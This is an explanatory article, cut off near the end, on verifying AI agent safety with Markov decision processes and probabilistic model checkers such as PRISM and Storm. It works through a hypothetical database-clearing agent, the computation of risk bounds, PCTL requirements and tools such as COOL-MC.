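# Markov decision processes as explicit models for verifying agent behaviour

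## What a Markov decision process is and what verifying an agent with one means

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making under uncertainty. It lists the situations an agent and its surroundings can be in, the actions the agent can take in each situation, and the probability of each situation that could follow each action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for planning sequences of decisions. It is now also the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring.

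Planners and reinforcement-learning researchers mostly use an MDP to find a good way of acting. Verification uses one for a narrower purpose. An engineer marks the situations the agent must not enter, and a program computes the probability that it ever enters one. The engineer can do this before deployment because it requires no trial run in the agent's real surroundings. However, the result describes the model, so it applies to the running agent only as far as the model matches that agent.

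### The parts of the model

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, write an MDP as a tuple, M = (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L). Its parts are:

- S, a finite set of states. A state records everything the modeller takes to matter at one moment, about the agent and its surroundings together.
- s₀, the state in which every run begins.
- Act, a finite set of actions. Act(s) stands for the actions available in state s.
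- P, the transition function. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each available action these probabilities add up to 1.
- AP, a set of labels such as "goal" and "unsafe", and L, which attaches to each state the labels that hold there. An unsafe state is simply a state with the label "unsafe".

Nothing in the mathematics settles which states deserve that last label. A person has to decide.

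In each step of a run, the agent picks an available action, and then the next state is drawn at random according to P. The MDP specifies probabilities for the next state but not for the agent's choice, so computer scientists call that choice nondeterministic.

Most textbook definitions add a reward for each state or action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, leaves rewards out of the tuple and treats them as an optional addition for measuring quantities such as power consumption or the number of lost requests. Checking whether an agent reaches an unsafe state does not require rewards, so the check does not depend on the reward the agent's developers used in training, which may have had little to do with safety.

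### An agent that has to clear a database

Suppose someone tells a software agent to clear an old database. The agent can delete the database immediately, make a backup first, or wait. Deleting without a backup sometimes destroys records somebody still needs. Deleting after a backup is much safer, though the backup is occasionally unreadable. The model has four states, and its probabilities are invented for illustration.

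| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | delete | done 0.9, lost 0.1 |
| start | back up | backed-up 0.8, start 0.2 |
| start | wait | start 1 |
| backed-up | delete | done 0.99, lost 0.01 |
| done | stay | done 1 |
| lost | stay | lost 1 |

"Lost" is the unsafe state and "done" is the goal. The two "stay" rows are there only because the definition of Forejt and colleagues requires at least one action in every state, so a run that has ended repeats its last state forever.

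A failed backup returns the agent to "start", where the next attempt again has a 0.8 chance of success, no matter how many attempts have failed. This is the Markov property, the assumption that the next step depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If real backups fail because the disk is full, the assumption is wrong for this table, since a second attempt would fail too. The usual fix is to add the missing fact to the state, here by splitting "start" into "start, no failure yet" and "start, after a failure", each with its own probabilities. Powell, in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, holds that all properly modelled problems are Markovian, but that any model of a real application may not be. The second claim is the worrying one for an actual agent.

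### Policies and induced chains

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In its most general form, it takes the history of the run so far and returns a probability for each available action. Other names for a policy include strategy, scheduler and, in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues, adversary. A policy is memoryless if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it always picks one action with certainty.

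"Start" is the only state where the database agent has a real choice, so it has exactly three memoryless deterministic policies: delete at once, keep trying to back up until it works and then delete, or wait for ever. Other policies mix these. For example, an agent might toss a coin in "start", or try one backup and delete anyway if it fails.

Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, the induced chain of that policy. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions the policy might take. If π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s, then the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

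P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

For the policy that backs up first, the chain goes from "start" to "backed-up" with probability 0.8 and back to "start" with 0.2, and from "backed-up" to "done" with 0.99 and "lost" with 0.01. The chain omits the delete and wait rows of "start". For an agent that tosses a fair coin between deleting and backing up, the probabilities in each of those two rows are halved, so "start" leads to "done" with probability 0.45, "lost" with 0.05, "backed-up" with 0.4 and "start" again with 0.1.

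If an agent has memory, the chain may need more than one copy of a state. For example, the policy "try one backup, then delete regardless" behaves differently on its second visit to "start", so the chain needs one copy of that state for before the attempt and another for after it. Forejt and colleagues give the general construction, which pairs each memory setting with the last action and the current state. The resulting chain is finite as long as the policy needs only finitely many memory settings. A policy with unlimited memory may need a separate state for each of infinitely many possible histories.

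Luckily, memory and dice matter less than one might expect. Gross and Spieker note that deterministic, memoryless policies are enough to attain the highest and lowest probabilities of eventually reaching a set of states. No clever mixture of deleting, waiting and backing up can make the database agent more likely to lose data than the worst of its three simple policies. (With a limit on the number of steps this can fail, since the best choice may then depend on how many steps remain.)

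### Asking about every policy, or about this one

A verification result computed on the MDP supports very different conclusions from one computed on an induced chain, so readers should find out early which kind they have.

Because the MDP leaves the agent's choices open, it gives a range of probabilities of losing data rather than a single value. The range runs from the smallest probability that any policy achieves to the largest. The maximum describes an agent that does the worst it can with the available actions, whether through malice or incompetence. If the maximum is acceptable, the engineer doesn't need to know how the agent chooses, and the result still holds if the agent is retrained, given a new prompt or replaced entirely, provided that the actions and their effects stay as listed.

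That guarantee is strong and often unobtainable. The worst policy for the database deletes immediately, which carries a risk of 0.1 according to the table. An engineer who wants a risk of at most 0.01 can either remove the delete permission until a backup exists, which changes the MDP, or show that this particular agent never deletes from "start", which is a claim about its policy.

The minimum can also mislead. From "start" it is zero because the agent can wait forever, so an engineer who looked only at this figure would approve an agent that never does its job. A safety requirement therefore normally needs to be paired with one about reaching the goal. The minimum is more informative when computed for each state. Gross and Spieker define the danger of a state as the lowest attainable probability of reaching an unsafe state from it. In "backed-up" the only action is to delete, so even a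 perfect agent there faces a danger of 0.01.

On an induced chain the range shrinks to one number, the probability for that policy. This number is usually lower than the MDP's maximum and far more relevant to the agent being verified, but it is also more fragile, because changing the agent's setup may change the chain. When Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) checked language models as policies in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, they fixed the random seeds so that a model would always answer the same prompt in the same way. They verified the language model together with the wording of the prompt and the code that turned its reply into an action, so a change to any of these may produce a different chain to check.

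Open choices do not always belong to the agent. According to Forejt and colleagues, they can also represent the unknown behaviour of an outside component, the order in which parallel processes run, or a part of the system too complicated to model in detail. If the database model also included a colleague who might start writing new records, fixing the agent's policy would leave the colleague's choices open, and the result would still be a range.

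### From a written model to a probability

The work itself runs through a fixed series of steps, much as Gross and colleagues describe it. The engineer writes the model in a formal language, marks the unsafe states, states a requirement and hands everything to a probabilistic model checker. PRISM is one such program and has its own modelling language. Storm is another; Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe a tool that handles both Markov chains and MDPs and accepts models in several languages, PRISM's among them. In that language the whole database example takes a dozen lines:

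```
mdp
// 0 = start, 1 = backed-up, 2 = done, 3 = lost
module database
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [delete] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [backup] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [wait]   s=0 -> 1:(s'=0);
  [delete] s=1 -> 0.99:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  [stay]   s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "unsafe" = (s=3);
```

Each line with an arrow is a row of the table, except that the two "stay" rows share a line, and s' means the value of s after the step. To get the induced chain of the policy that backs up first, the engineer removes the delete and wait lines for s=0 and changes the first word to "dtmc", for discrete-time Markov chain.

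The engineer writes the requirement in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). The formula `P<=0.01 [ F "unsafe" ]` means that the probability of eventually (F) reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01. On a chain, the checker compares a single probability with this limit. On an MDP, the formula holds only if the probability is within the limit under every policy. The engineer can also ask for the probability itself, with `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` on a chain and `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?` in place of `P=?` on an MDP.

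If the requirement fails, the engineer will want to know which paths violate it. For the database MDP, one path (start, delete, lost) is enough to show the failure, because its probability is 0.1, ten times the limit. In larger models, often no single path exceeds the limit, and the evidence is a set of improbable paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. In both cases, the engineer can use the paths to look for what to repair in the agent, its permissions or the model.

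For a language-model agent, most of the difficulty is in the first step. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines the state of such an agent as the history of its interaction so far, and its actions as pieces of text such as replies, code edits and tool calls. This is natural and makes the Markov property easy to satisfy, because the state includes everything the agent has seen. But a history only grows, so no run returns to an earlier state, and the table would be too large to write out.

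Verification therefore needs a coarser description. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment by the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions chosen by domain experts, so n questions give at most 2ⁿ states. Its motivating example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions must cover whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and how long it has been away. Without the time away, a robot that left one minute ago would share a state with one that left nine minutes ago, although only the second is close to breaking the rule. The paper also assumes that domain experts define what counts as unsafe, so the resulting probability depends on their judgement as well as on the arithmetic.

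### How this differs from testing and from inspecting the network

Testing means running the agent on chosen inputs and watching what happens. The policy that backs up first loses data in one run out of a hundred, so a tester who tries a hundred runs has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of seeing no loss at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the tester needs 299 runs. Rarer failures need proportionally more runs. A model checker, by contrast, takes account of every state the agent could reach, however improbable.

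A test, by contrast, exercises the real agent on a real system (or a copy of one) and can expose a failure that no modeller thought of. The checker covers everything in the model but nothing outside it. Statistical model checking is a middle course in which a program simulates many runs of the model and reports an estimate with a margin of error. Like the exact method, it misses anything the model omits. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) say in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that it works particularly well on Markov chains, where no choices remain open, and for questions with a finite time limit.

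Another approach would be to examine the weights of the neural network that many modern agents use to choose their actions. The network computes an action or some text from an input, and its weights contain no list of states or transition probabilities. Even a complete understanding of the weights would not give the probability of losing data without some model of the agent's surroundings, because how often backups fail depends on the backup system.

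Gross and Spieker describe the internal computations of a learned policy as not interpretable by humans. Formal methods can verify networks directly, but Gross and colleagues point out that most of these methods depend on the network's architecture and size. Checking an induced chain avoids this dependence because it uses the network only to look up the action for each state.

The check covers only the Markov chain that the policy induces on the model, not anything else about the network. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) states formally that two policies with identical induced chains are observationally indistinguishable. Two agents with quite different weights may both back up before deleting, and they will receive exactly the same result. They could still behave differently on an input that the model has no state for.

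### Where the method came from

Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard studied decision processes to find good decisions, not to prove safety. Bellman, who named dynamic programming, began working on "multistage decision processes" after a colleague at the RAND Corporation suggested the subject in 1949, according to memoir excerpts selected by Stuart Dreyfus. Howard was writing his thesis on the subject in 1957 and published *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* in 1960. Howard (2002) recalled that he had not known of Bellman's ideas on improving a policy step by step, though he said his adviser might have.

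Verification began with computer scientists who wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Kwiatkowska and colleagues date some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when researchers devised algorithms for computing the probability that a program satisfies a logical specification. PCTL followed, for Markov chains in 1994 and for MDPs in 1995, and researchers built practical tools around it. They first applied these methods mostly to distributed algorithms and communication protocols. More recent work has clearly shifted towards robots and other autonomous systems, and with that towards using the same methods to construct a policy that meets a specification.

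In a fairly early application to software agents, Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge's *Uncertain Agent Verification through Probabilistic Model-Checking* used PRISM to study a buyer and a seller who take turns making offers for a single item under a deadline of 20 time steps. Each accepts an offer with a probability that depends on its value. Since the bargaining strategies were fixed in advance, the model was a Markov chain with no choices left open. PRISM computed how likely the two were to agree at each price and at each moment. The study was a demonstration on a toy problem and examined bargaining outcomes, not safety.

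*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) reports non-probabilistic checks of agents' decision-making and names a probabilistic safety result as a goal for later work. For example, if sensors and actions each work correctly in 98% of cases, one would prove that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad state. The plan was to prove such results by linking the agent checker to PRISM.

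Work of this kind on language-model agents began in 2025, when Wang and colleagues learned Markov chains from records of agents' behaviour and used them to predict violations, and Gross and colleagues built induced chains from language models' answers and checked them with Storm. It is still uncommon. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. One of them, ProbGuard, relied on Markov chains or MDPs, and thirteen relied on temporal logic without probabilities. The count of one is probably a little low, because a repeat of the search found ten eligible papers that the first had missed, including another system built on an MDP, and the 38 do not include the tool by Gross and colleagues.

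## How the risk of reaching an unsafe state is computed

The computation rests on theorems that hold for every MDP with finitely many states and actions, whether it models a database agent or a lift, so no new experiment is needed to check that they apply to a new case. A proof is the strongest evidence for a claim about a model, but it does not show that the model's probabilities are right. The program that does the arithmetic can also contain bugs, stop too early or round numbers in the wrong direction.

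### The equations

Let x(s) stand for the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. An agent that takes action a in s lands in s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and then faces the risk that belongs to s′. The risk of taking a is therefore the average of the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the worst policy takes whichever action has the largest average. This gives three cases:

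- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- x(s) = 0 if no run from s can reach an unsafe state.
- x(s) = max over a in Act(s) of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) in every other state, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

These are Bellman equations, after Richard Bellman. One number per state is enough because of the Markov property. The equations for the minimum risk use min instead of max, and they set the value to 0 for every state from which at least one policy is certain to avoid the unsafe states.

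In the database example, x(lost) = 1 and x(done) = 0. From "backed-up" the only action is to delete, so x(backed-up) = 0.01. That leaves one unknown:

x(start) = max{0.1, 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · x(start), x(start)}

The three terms are for deleting, backing up and waiting. The values 0.1, 0.5 and 1 all solve the equation, because the term for waiting always equals x(start). To choose among the solutions, Forejt and colleagues use the known theorem that the maximum probabilities are the least solution. The larger solutions assign waiting a risk it doesn't have, since an agent that waits forever loses no data. The worst policy is therefore to delete at once, which loses data with probability 0.1.

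The minimum is better behaved. Once the states that some policy can keep safe have the value 0, its equations have exactly one solution.

### Finding the zeros and ones first

Before doing any arithmetic, a model checker finds the states whose risk is exactly 0 or 1. It treats the model as a graph and uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities.

To find the states with a maximum risk of 0, the program starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state with at least one action that might lead into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add, and the states left out are the ones with a maximum risk of 0. In the database example, the set starts with only "lost". The program then adds "start" and "backed-up", because deleting in either state may lose data. This leaves out only "done", so its maximum risk is 0.

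For the minimum, a state joins the set only if every one of its actions might lead into it. "Backed-up" joins because its only action is deleting. "Start" does not, because waiting only leads back to "start". The minimum risk from "start" is therefore 0, which the program finds without any multiplication.

A similar search finds the states that cannot escape. For the minimum, the program starts with all the states that have a positive minimum risk and removes any state with an action that might leave the set, repeating until nothing changes. Here "backed-up" is removed because deleting there usually ends in "done", and only "lost" remains, with a risk of 1.

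The result of the graph search depends on which transitions the model includes, not on their exact probabilities. If unreadable backups are three times as common as the engineer assumed, the same states still have risk 0. But if the model omits even one transition that can really happen, the search may assign risk 0 to a state whose true risk is small but positive.

### Value iteration and linear programming

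Most checkers solve the equations for the remaining states by value iteration. The program first guesses a risk of 0 for every state that is not unsafe. It then puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equations to get new guesses, and repeats. After n passes, the value for a state is the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from it within n steps. The values therefore never fall, and they approach the true ones from below.

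Take an agent that in "start" deletes with probability 0.25 and otherwise backs up. Its policy leaves no choice open, so the maximum disappears from the equation:

x = 0.25 · 0.1 + 0.75 · (0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2x) = 0.031 + 0.15x

The solution is 0.031 / 0.85, about 0.0365. Value iteration converges to it quickly. The first pass gives 0.025, the probability of deleting at once and losing data. The second gives 0.03475, because within two steps the agent can also lose data by deleting after a good backup that proves unreadable (0.006) or by deleting carelessly after a failed one (0.00375). The third pass gives about 0.0362 and the fourth about 0.0364. Each pass after the first shrinks the remaining error to 15% of what it was, because 15% is the probability that the agent is back in "start".

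Linear programming finds the values in a different way. A linear program asks for the smallest (or largest) value of a sum, subject to a list of inequalities. For the maximum risk, the program minimises the sum of all the x(s) while requiring each x(s) to be at least as large as the average for each available action. The database example gives these conditions:

- x(backed-up) ≥ 0.01
- x(start) ≥ 0.1
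- x(start) ≥ 0.8 · x(backed-up) + 0.2 · x(start)
- x(start) ≥ x(start)

The smallest values that satisfy the conditions are 0.01 and 0.1. Waiting adds only the last condition, which is always true, and minimising the sum selects the least solution. For the minimum risk, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the sum.

Value iteration is usually the better method in practice, although linear programming has stronger theoretical guarantees. Linear programming gives exact answers in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that it is easy to construct a model on which value iteration takes exponentially long to reach a given precision. However, when Forejt and colleagues timed several methods on models with up to 1.9 million states, they left out linear programming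 because it did not scale to models of that size. Value iteration took 3.5 seconds and 118 passes on a network protocol with about 1.46 million states, but more than six minutes and 70,681 passes on a consensus protocol with only 166,016 states. Its running time can evidently depend more on how slowly probability moves through a model than on the number of states.

Either method computes a risk for every state, not just the first one, and a shield needs these risks to decide whether to block an action. An engineer can also find the worst policy by picking, in each state, an action that attains the maximum, but this can fail when actions tie. With x(start) = 0.1, deleting attains the maximum in "start", but so does waiting, because its average is 1 · 0.1. A program that broke the tie in favour of waiting would report a policy that never loses anything as the most dangerous one. Forejt and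 colleagues avoid this by changing the recorded action only when the new value is strictly higher than the old one.

### The safest agent does nothing

From "start" the maximum risk is 0.1 and the minimum is 0. If the engineer bars the agent from waiting, the equation for the minimum becomes

x = min{0.1, 0.008 + 0.2x}

and its solution is 0.01. That is the risk of the policy that keeps trying to back up and then deletes. It cannot go lower, because every run that clears the database after a backup takes the 1% chance that the backup is unreadable. A requirement that the risk be at most 0.005 would therefore admit only agents that have some chance of never finishing the job.

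The requirement to reach the goal that must accompany the safety requirement should normally include a deadline. Suppose an agent in "start" waits with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise makes a backup. It loses data with probability 0.01 and finishes with probability 0.99, just like the agent that never waits, but it spends about a thousand steps on average before it tries to make one.

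The same policy must also meet both requirements. If the MDP allows waiting, not every policy finishes the job, so the engineer either checks the chain induced by the actual agent or asks whether any single policy meets both requirements. Model checkers can answer the second question using multi-objective checking. In the database example, a policy that backs up first satisfies both, with a risk of at most 0.01 and a success probability of at least 0.99.

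### When to stop

Value iteration reaches the exact answer only in the limit, so the program has to stop at an approximation. Stopping when a pass changes no value by more than some small amount, typically one millionth, does not guarantee that the approximation is close to the exact answer.

Suppose an agent tidies a file store every night. Each night there is a one in ten million chance that it wipes live data, and an equal chance that somebody retires it. (The numbers are again invented.) The probability that it eventually wipes live data is therefore 0.5. The first pass of value iteration changes the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001, which is less than a millionth, so the program stops and reports a risk of one in ten million. The graph search does not help, since the true answer is neither 0 nor 1. If the program measures the change relative to the current value, it stops later, after some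 912,000 passes, but its answer of 0.083 is still wrong.

The estimates from value iteration rise towards the true probability of reaching an unsafe state, so any error from stopping early understates the risk.

This has happened in widely used tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) gave PRISM and Storm a small MDP on which the correct maximum was 0.75. With the precision set to one millionth, both programs returned 0.7248. A setting a hundred times finer gave 0.7497, still without a guarantee. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), standard value iteration in popular model checkers had, until about a decade earlier, yielded only lower bounds with no sound rule for stopping. It is therefore worth checking which method produced an older verification result.

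Interval iteration repairs the rule. The program runs a second sequence alongside the first, with initial guesses of 1 in place of 0 for the states whose risk is still unknown. One sequence rises, the other falls, and the true value always lies between them. For the agent that deletes with probability 0.25, whose risk is 0.03647 to five places, the values for "start" are:

| Passes | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
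|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02500 | 0.77500 |
| 2 | 0.03475 | 0.14725 |
| 3 | 0.03621 | 0.05309 |
| 4 | 0.03643 | 0.03896 |
| 5 | 0.03646 | 0.03684 |
| 6 | 0.03647 | 0.03653 |

The program can stop when the two columns are close enough, and the gap between them bounds the error. If the engineer only wants to compare the risk with a limit, the program can often stop sooner. One pass is enough to show that the risk exceeds a limit of 0.01, because it puts the risk at 0.025 or more. Four passes are enough to show that the risk is within a limit of 0.05.

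Sometimes the limit stays inside the interval. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) proposes that the program should then return "unknown". This happens with the agent that always backs up first if the limit is 0.01. Its risk is exactly 0.01, so the upper value never reaches the limit, and only an exact method can determine whether the agent meets it.

Guaranteeing a sound result takes extra time. Interval iteration needed roughly 300,000 passes on a small example from Quatmann and Katoen. Their alternative computes the bounds from the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps, and they report an average speed-up of about 20% across a large set of benchmarks.

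### Loops that block the upper bound

In the full database MDP, the upper guess for "start" never falls below its initial value of 1, because each pass takes the maximum over the three actions and waiting always returns the current guess. The lower sequence reaches the true value of 0.1 after one pass, so the interval stays at 0.1 to 1 from then on.

The cause is an end component, a set of states and actions within which an agent can remain forever. The state "start" with the action "wait" is one. Backing up is not part of it, because it leaves "start" with probability 0.8. The states "done" and "lost" with their "stay" actions are also end components, but they cause no problem because their values are already fixed.

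The solution is to collapse each problematic end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. In the database example, this deletes "wait". The upper values for "start" are then 1, 0.208 and 0.1 over the first three passes, and the bounds meet. Collapsing does not change the maximum, because moving around inside the component brings the agent no closer to an unsafe state. It would change the minimum, from 0 to 0.01 in the example, so the program relies there on the graph search, which has already given "start" the value 0.

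### Checking the checker

Two-sided bounds are sound if the arithmetic is exact, but most programs use floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation. A rounding error can push an upper bound slightly below the true value. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list rounding as one of four sources of wrong results, along with ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, and errors in the external software that a checker uses. Rounding the lower values down and the upper values up makes the bounds provably correct, but the iteration may then slow down or fail to converge.

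Their main proposal is that the checker should output a certificate, a short proof that somebody else can check. For an upper bound on the maximum risk, the certificate lists one value per state, with 1 for every unsafe state. It is valid if, in every other state, no action gives a probability-weighted average of the next states' values above that state's own value. For the database, the values are 0.1 for "start", 0.01 for "backed-up", 0 for "done" and 1 for "lost". In "start", the averages are 0.1 for deleting, 0.028 for backing up and 0.1 for waiting, none above 0.1. Checks like this can be done by hand, and they confirm that no policy loses data with a probability above 0.1 in this model.

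Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated a certificate checker from that proof. While they were adding certificates to Storm, the checks helped them find and fix bugs in the implementation. When a safety case depends on a single number, a certificate seems well worth the modest extra computation, because it lets readers trust a small checker instead of the large program that computed the number. The certificate doesn't show that the model itself is accurate.

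### Writing the requirement in PCTL

PCTL formulas come in two kinds. A state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false of a whole run. The operator P connects them: `P<=p [ψ]` is true in a state if, under every policy, the runs from that state that satisfy the path formula ψ have a total probability of at most p. Engineers can equally write <, >= or >. Path formulas use a handful of operators:

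- `X a`: a holds in the next state.
- `F a`: a holds at some point. `F<=k a` means within k steps.
- `G a`: a holds in every state of the run.
- `a U b`: b holds at some point, and a holds at every moment before that ("until").

An engineer might put three requirements to the database agent, with the label "goal" on "done" and the label "backup" on "backed-up":

- The agent loses data with probability at most 0.01. `P<=0.01 [ F "unsafe" ]`
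- The agent finishes within three steps with probability at least 0.95. `P>=0.95 [ F<=3 "goal" ]`
- With probability at least 0.99, the agent has a backup before the run ends either way. `P>=0.99 [ !("goal" | "unsafe") U "backup" ]`

In these formulas the exclamation mark means "not" and the upright bar means "or". The induced chains of four policies give the following probabilities:

| Policy in "start" | Loses data | Finishes within three steps | Has a backup before the end |
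|---|---|---|---|
| Back up until it works | 0.01 | 0.9504 | 1 |
| Delete at once | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Delete with probability 0.25, otherwise back up | 0.0365 | 0.9469 | 0.7059 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent that backs up first meets all three requirements. An agent that waits forever meets the safety requirement perfectly but fails the other two.

The probability is easiest to compute for the requirement with a deadline. If the deadline is three steps, three passes of value iteration give the probability, so no stopping rule is needed.

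State formulas can also contain other state formulas. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a system that, whenever it is down, almost surely reaches a state from which it has a better than 0.99 chance of staying up for 100 time units. The checker first finds and labels the states where the inner formula is true, then checks the outer formula as an ordinary question about reaching those states. Nested formulas need care on an MDP because each P ranges over all policies separately, and the worst policy for the inner formula may not be the worst for the outer one.

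### Rules about what happened earlier

Many rules, such as "never delete before a backup", concern the order of events. The four-state database model cannot express this rule as a set of forbidden states, because its "done" state does not record whether a backup came first.

The solution is to add a small automaton, which has a few states of its own and moves between them as events occur. This rule needs three states: "no backup yet", "backup exists" and "violated". The automaton starts in "no backup yet" and moves to "backup exists" when the model enters "backed-up". If the agent deletes before then, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

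The checker then builds the product of the model and the automaton, a larger MDP in which each state pairs a model state with an automaton state. Six of the twelve possible pairs are reachable. Deleting from "start" now leads to "done, violated" with probability 0.9 and to "lost, violated" with probability 0.1, whereas deleting from "backed-up" leads to "done, backup exists" or "lost, backup exists". The rule about history is now a question about reaching a state marked "violated", so every method described so far applies unchanged.

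This works because each event leads the deterministic automaton to exactly one next state. Every run of the model therefore matches exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. The lowest probability of obeying the rule is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching a violation. Forejt and colleagues demonstrate this on a machine that should issue a warning before it shuts down. A detector sends it to the warning with probability 0.8 and straight to shutdown with probability 0.2, so the machine obeys the rule with probability 0.8.

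For the agent that deletes with probability 0.25, the probability v of a violation satisfies v = 0.25 + 0.15v, so v is about 0.294. The agent breaks the rule in about 29% of runs but loses data in fewer than 4%. Violations of this kind of rule give an engineer a much more frequent signal than the harm the rule guards against, but many of them occur in runs where nothing bad happens.

If the automaton had moved to "backup exists" when the agent *attempted* a backup, the figure would have been 0.25, because runs in which the agent tried, failed and deleted anyway would have been classified as safe. Both automata are reasonable readings of the English sentence, but only the one that requires the backup to succeed classifies every deletion without a backup as unsafe.

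Some requirements cannot be definitely broken at any one moment in a run, such as the requirement that a robot keep returning to its charging station forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these requirements. The checker translates the LTL formula into an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs, forms the product of the automaton and the model, and looks for end components in which the requirement holds forever. It then computes the probability of reaching those components, which is again the probability of reaching a set of states. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Forejt and colleagues note that in practice the formula and the automaton are both much smaller than the model.

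### Counterexamples

In ordinary model checking, one bad run is a counterexample. A requirement that the probability of a bad run be at most p allows some bad runs, so its counterexample is usually a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than p.

For the agent that deletes with probability 0.25, suppose the limit is 0.03. Two runs are enough to show that the agent exceeds it. In one, the agent deletes at once and loses data (probability 0.025). In the other, it makes a backup, deletes and finds the backup unreadable (0.006). Their total probability is 0.031. If the limit is 0.036, the checker needs five runs, including one in which two backups fail before the agent deletes anyway. The list gets longer as the limit gets closer to the true risk, and a reader learns little from a list of thousands of runs.

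An alternative is to show a part of the model that exceeds the limit by itself. If the limit is 0.028, the states "start" and "lost" are enough. Counting only the runs that stay within these two states, the agent loses data with probability 0.025 / 0.85, or about 0.029. These runs cover careless deletion after any number of failed backups and account for four-fifths of the total risk. The engineer can see that better backups would barely help and that the agent has to stop deleting data without a backup.

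On an MDP, the counterexample must also include a policy, because runs have probabilities only once a policy fixes the agent's choices. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that some policy always witnesses a lower bound on a maximum probability. Exhibiting the policy that deletes at once is enough to refute "no policy has a risk above 0.05". Proving such a claim requires something that covers every policy, such as the list of values Chatterjee and colleagues use.

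Violations of "at least p" requirements need different evidence. If the agent waits forever, no finite run can show that it will never finish, so the evidence is the policy together with the loop in which the agent is stuck.

### How the cost grows

Checking a PCTL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the model, meaning the total number of choices in all its states, and linear in the length of the formula. In practice, checking is difficult when the model is very large.

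Engineers usually describe a system with variables rather than listing its states one by one. According to the PRISM manual, the values of all the variables together make up the state. Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, which is known as the state explosion problem. Twenty such variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, which a current checker can handle. Forty give about 1.1 trillion, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take almost nine terabytes. The environment of an agent that uses a browser, a file system and an email account has far more than forty yes-or-no variables.

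Not every combination of values can occur, and checkers usually build only the states a run can reach. The number of states also depends heavily on what the modeller leaves out. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Each state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the last throw of the die. The model omits the number of players, since everyone plays on the same side, and the contents of the basket, which follow from what is left on the trees. Even so, a version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

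Rules about history make the problem worse, because the product can have as many states as the model's state count times the automaton's. The rule "never delete before a backup" multiplies the number of states by at most three. A rule that a robot may leave a lit stove unattended for no more than ten minutes needs a timer, which can multiply the number of states by about 600 if it counts seconds.

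Symbolic methods take advantage of regular structure by storing the transitions as a compressed diagram in which repeated patterns appear only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states in this way. Communication protocols suit these methods because they consist of a few similar components following short rules. A policy held in a neural network probably has much less repetition, and engineers more often use abstraction for such agents, which treats many real states as one but gives less exact answers.

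## Checking trained policies exactly on a model supplied in advance

A trained policy usually visits only some of the states in its MDP. An engineer checking only that policy can leave out the others, and the reduced model is sometimes small enough to check exactly even when the whole MDP is too large. However, somebody must first write down the MDP, so the method suits games, simulators and machines with known rules much better than an agent on the open internet.

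### Building only the states that the policy can reach

COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez published in 2022, connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. It takes an MDP written in PRISM's language, a policy and a PCTL formula, and builds the induced chain one state at a time:

1. It starts a list of unexplored states that contains only the initial state.
2. It takes a state off the list and queries the policy for its action there.
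3. It looks up that action in the MDP and adds the action's transitions to the chain. Any next state it has not seen before goes on the list.
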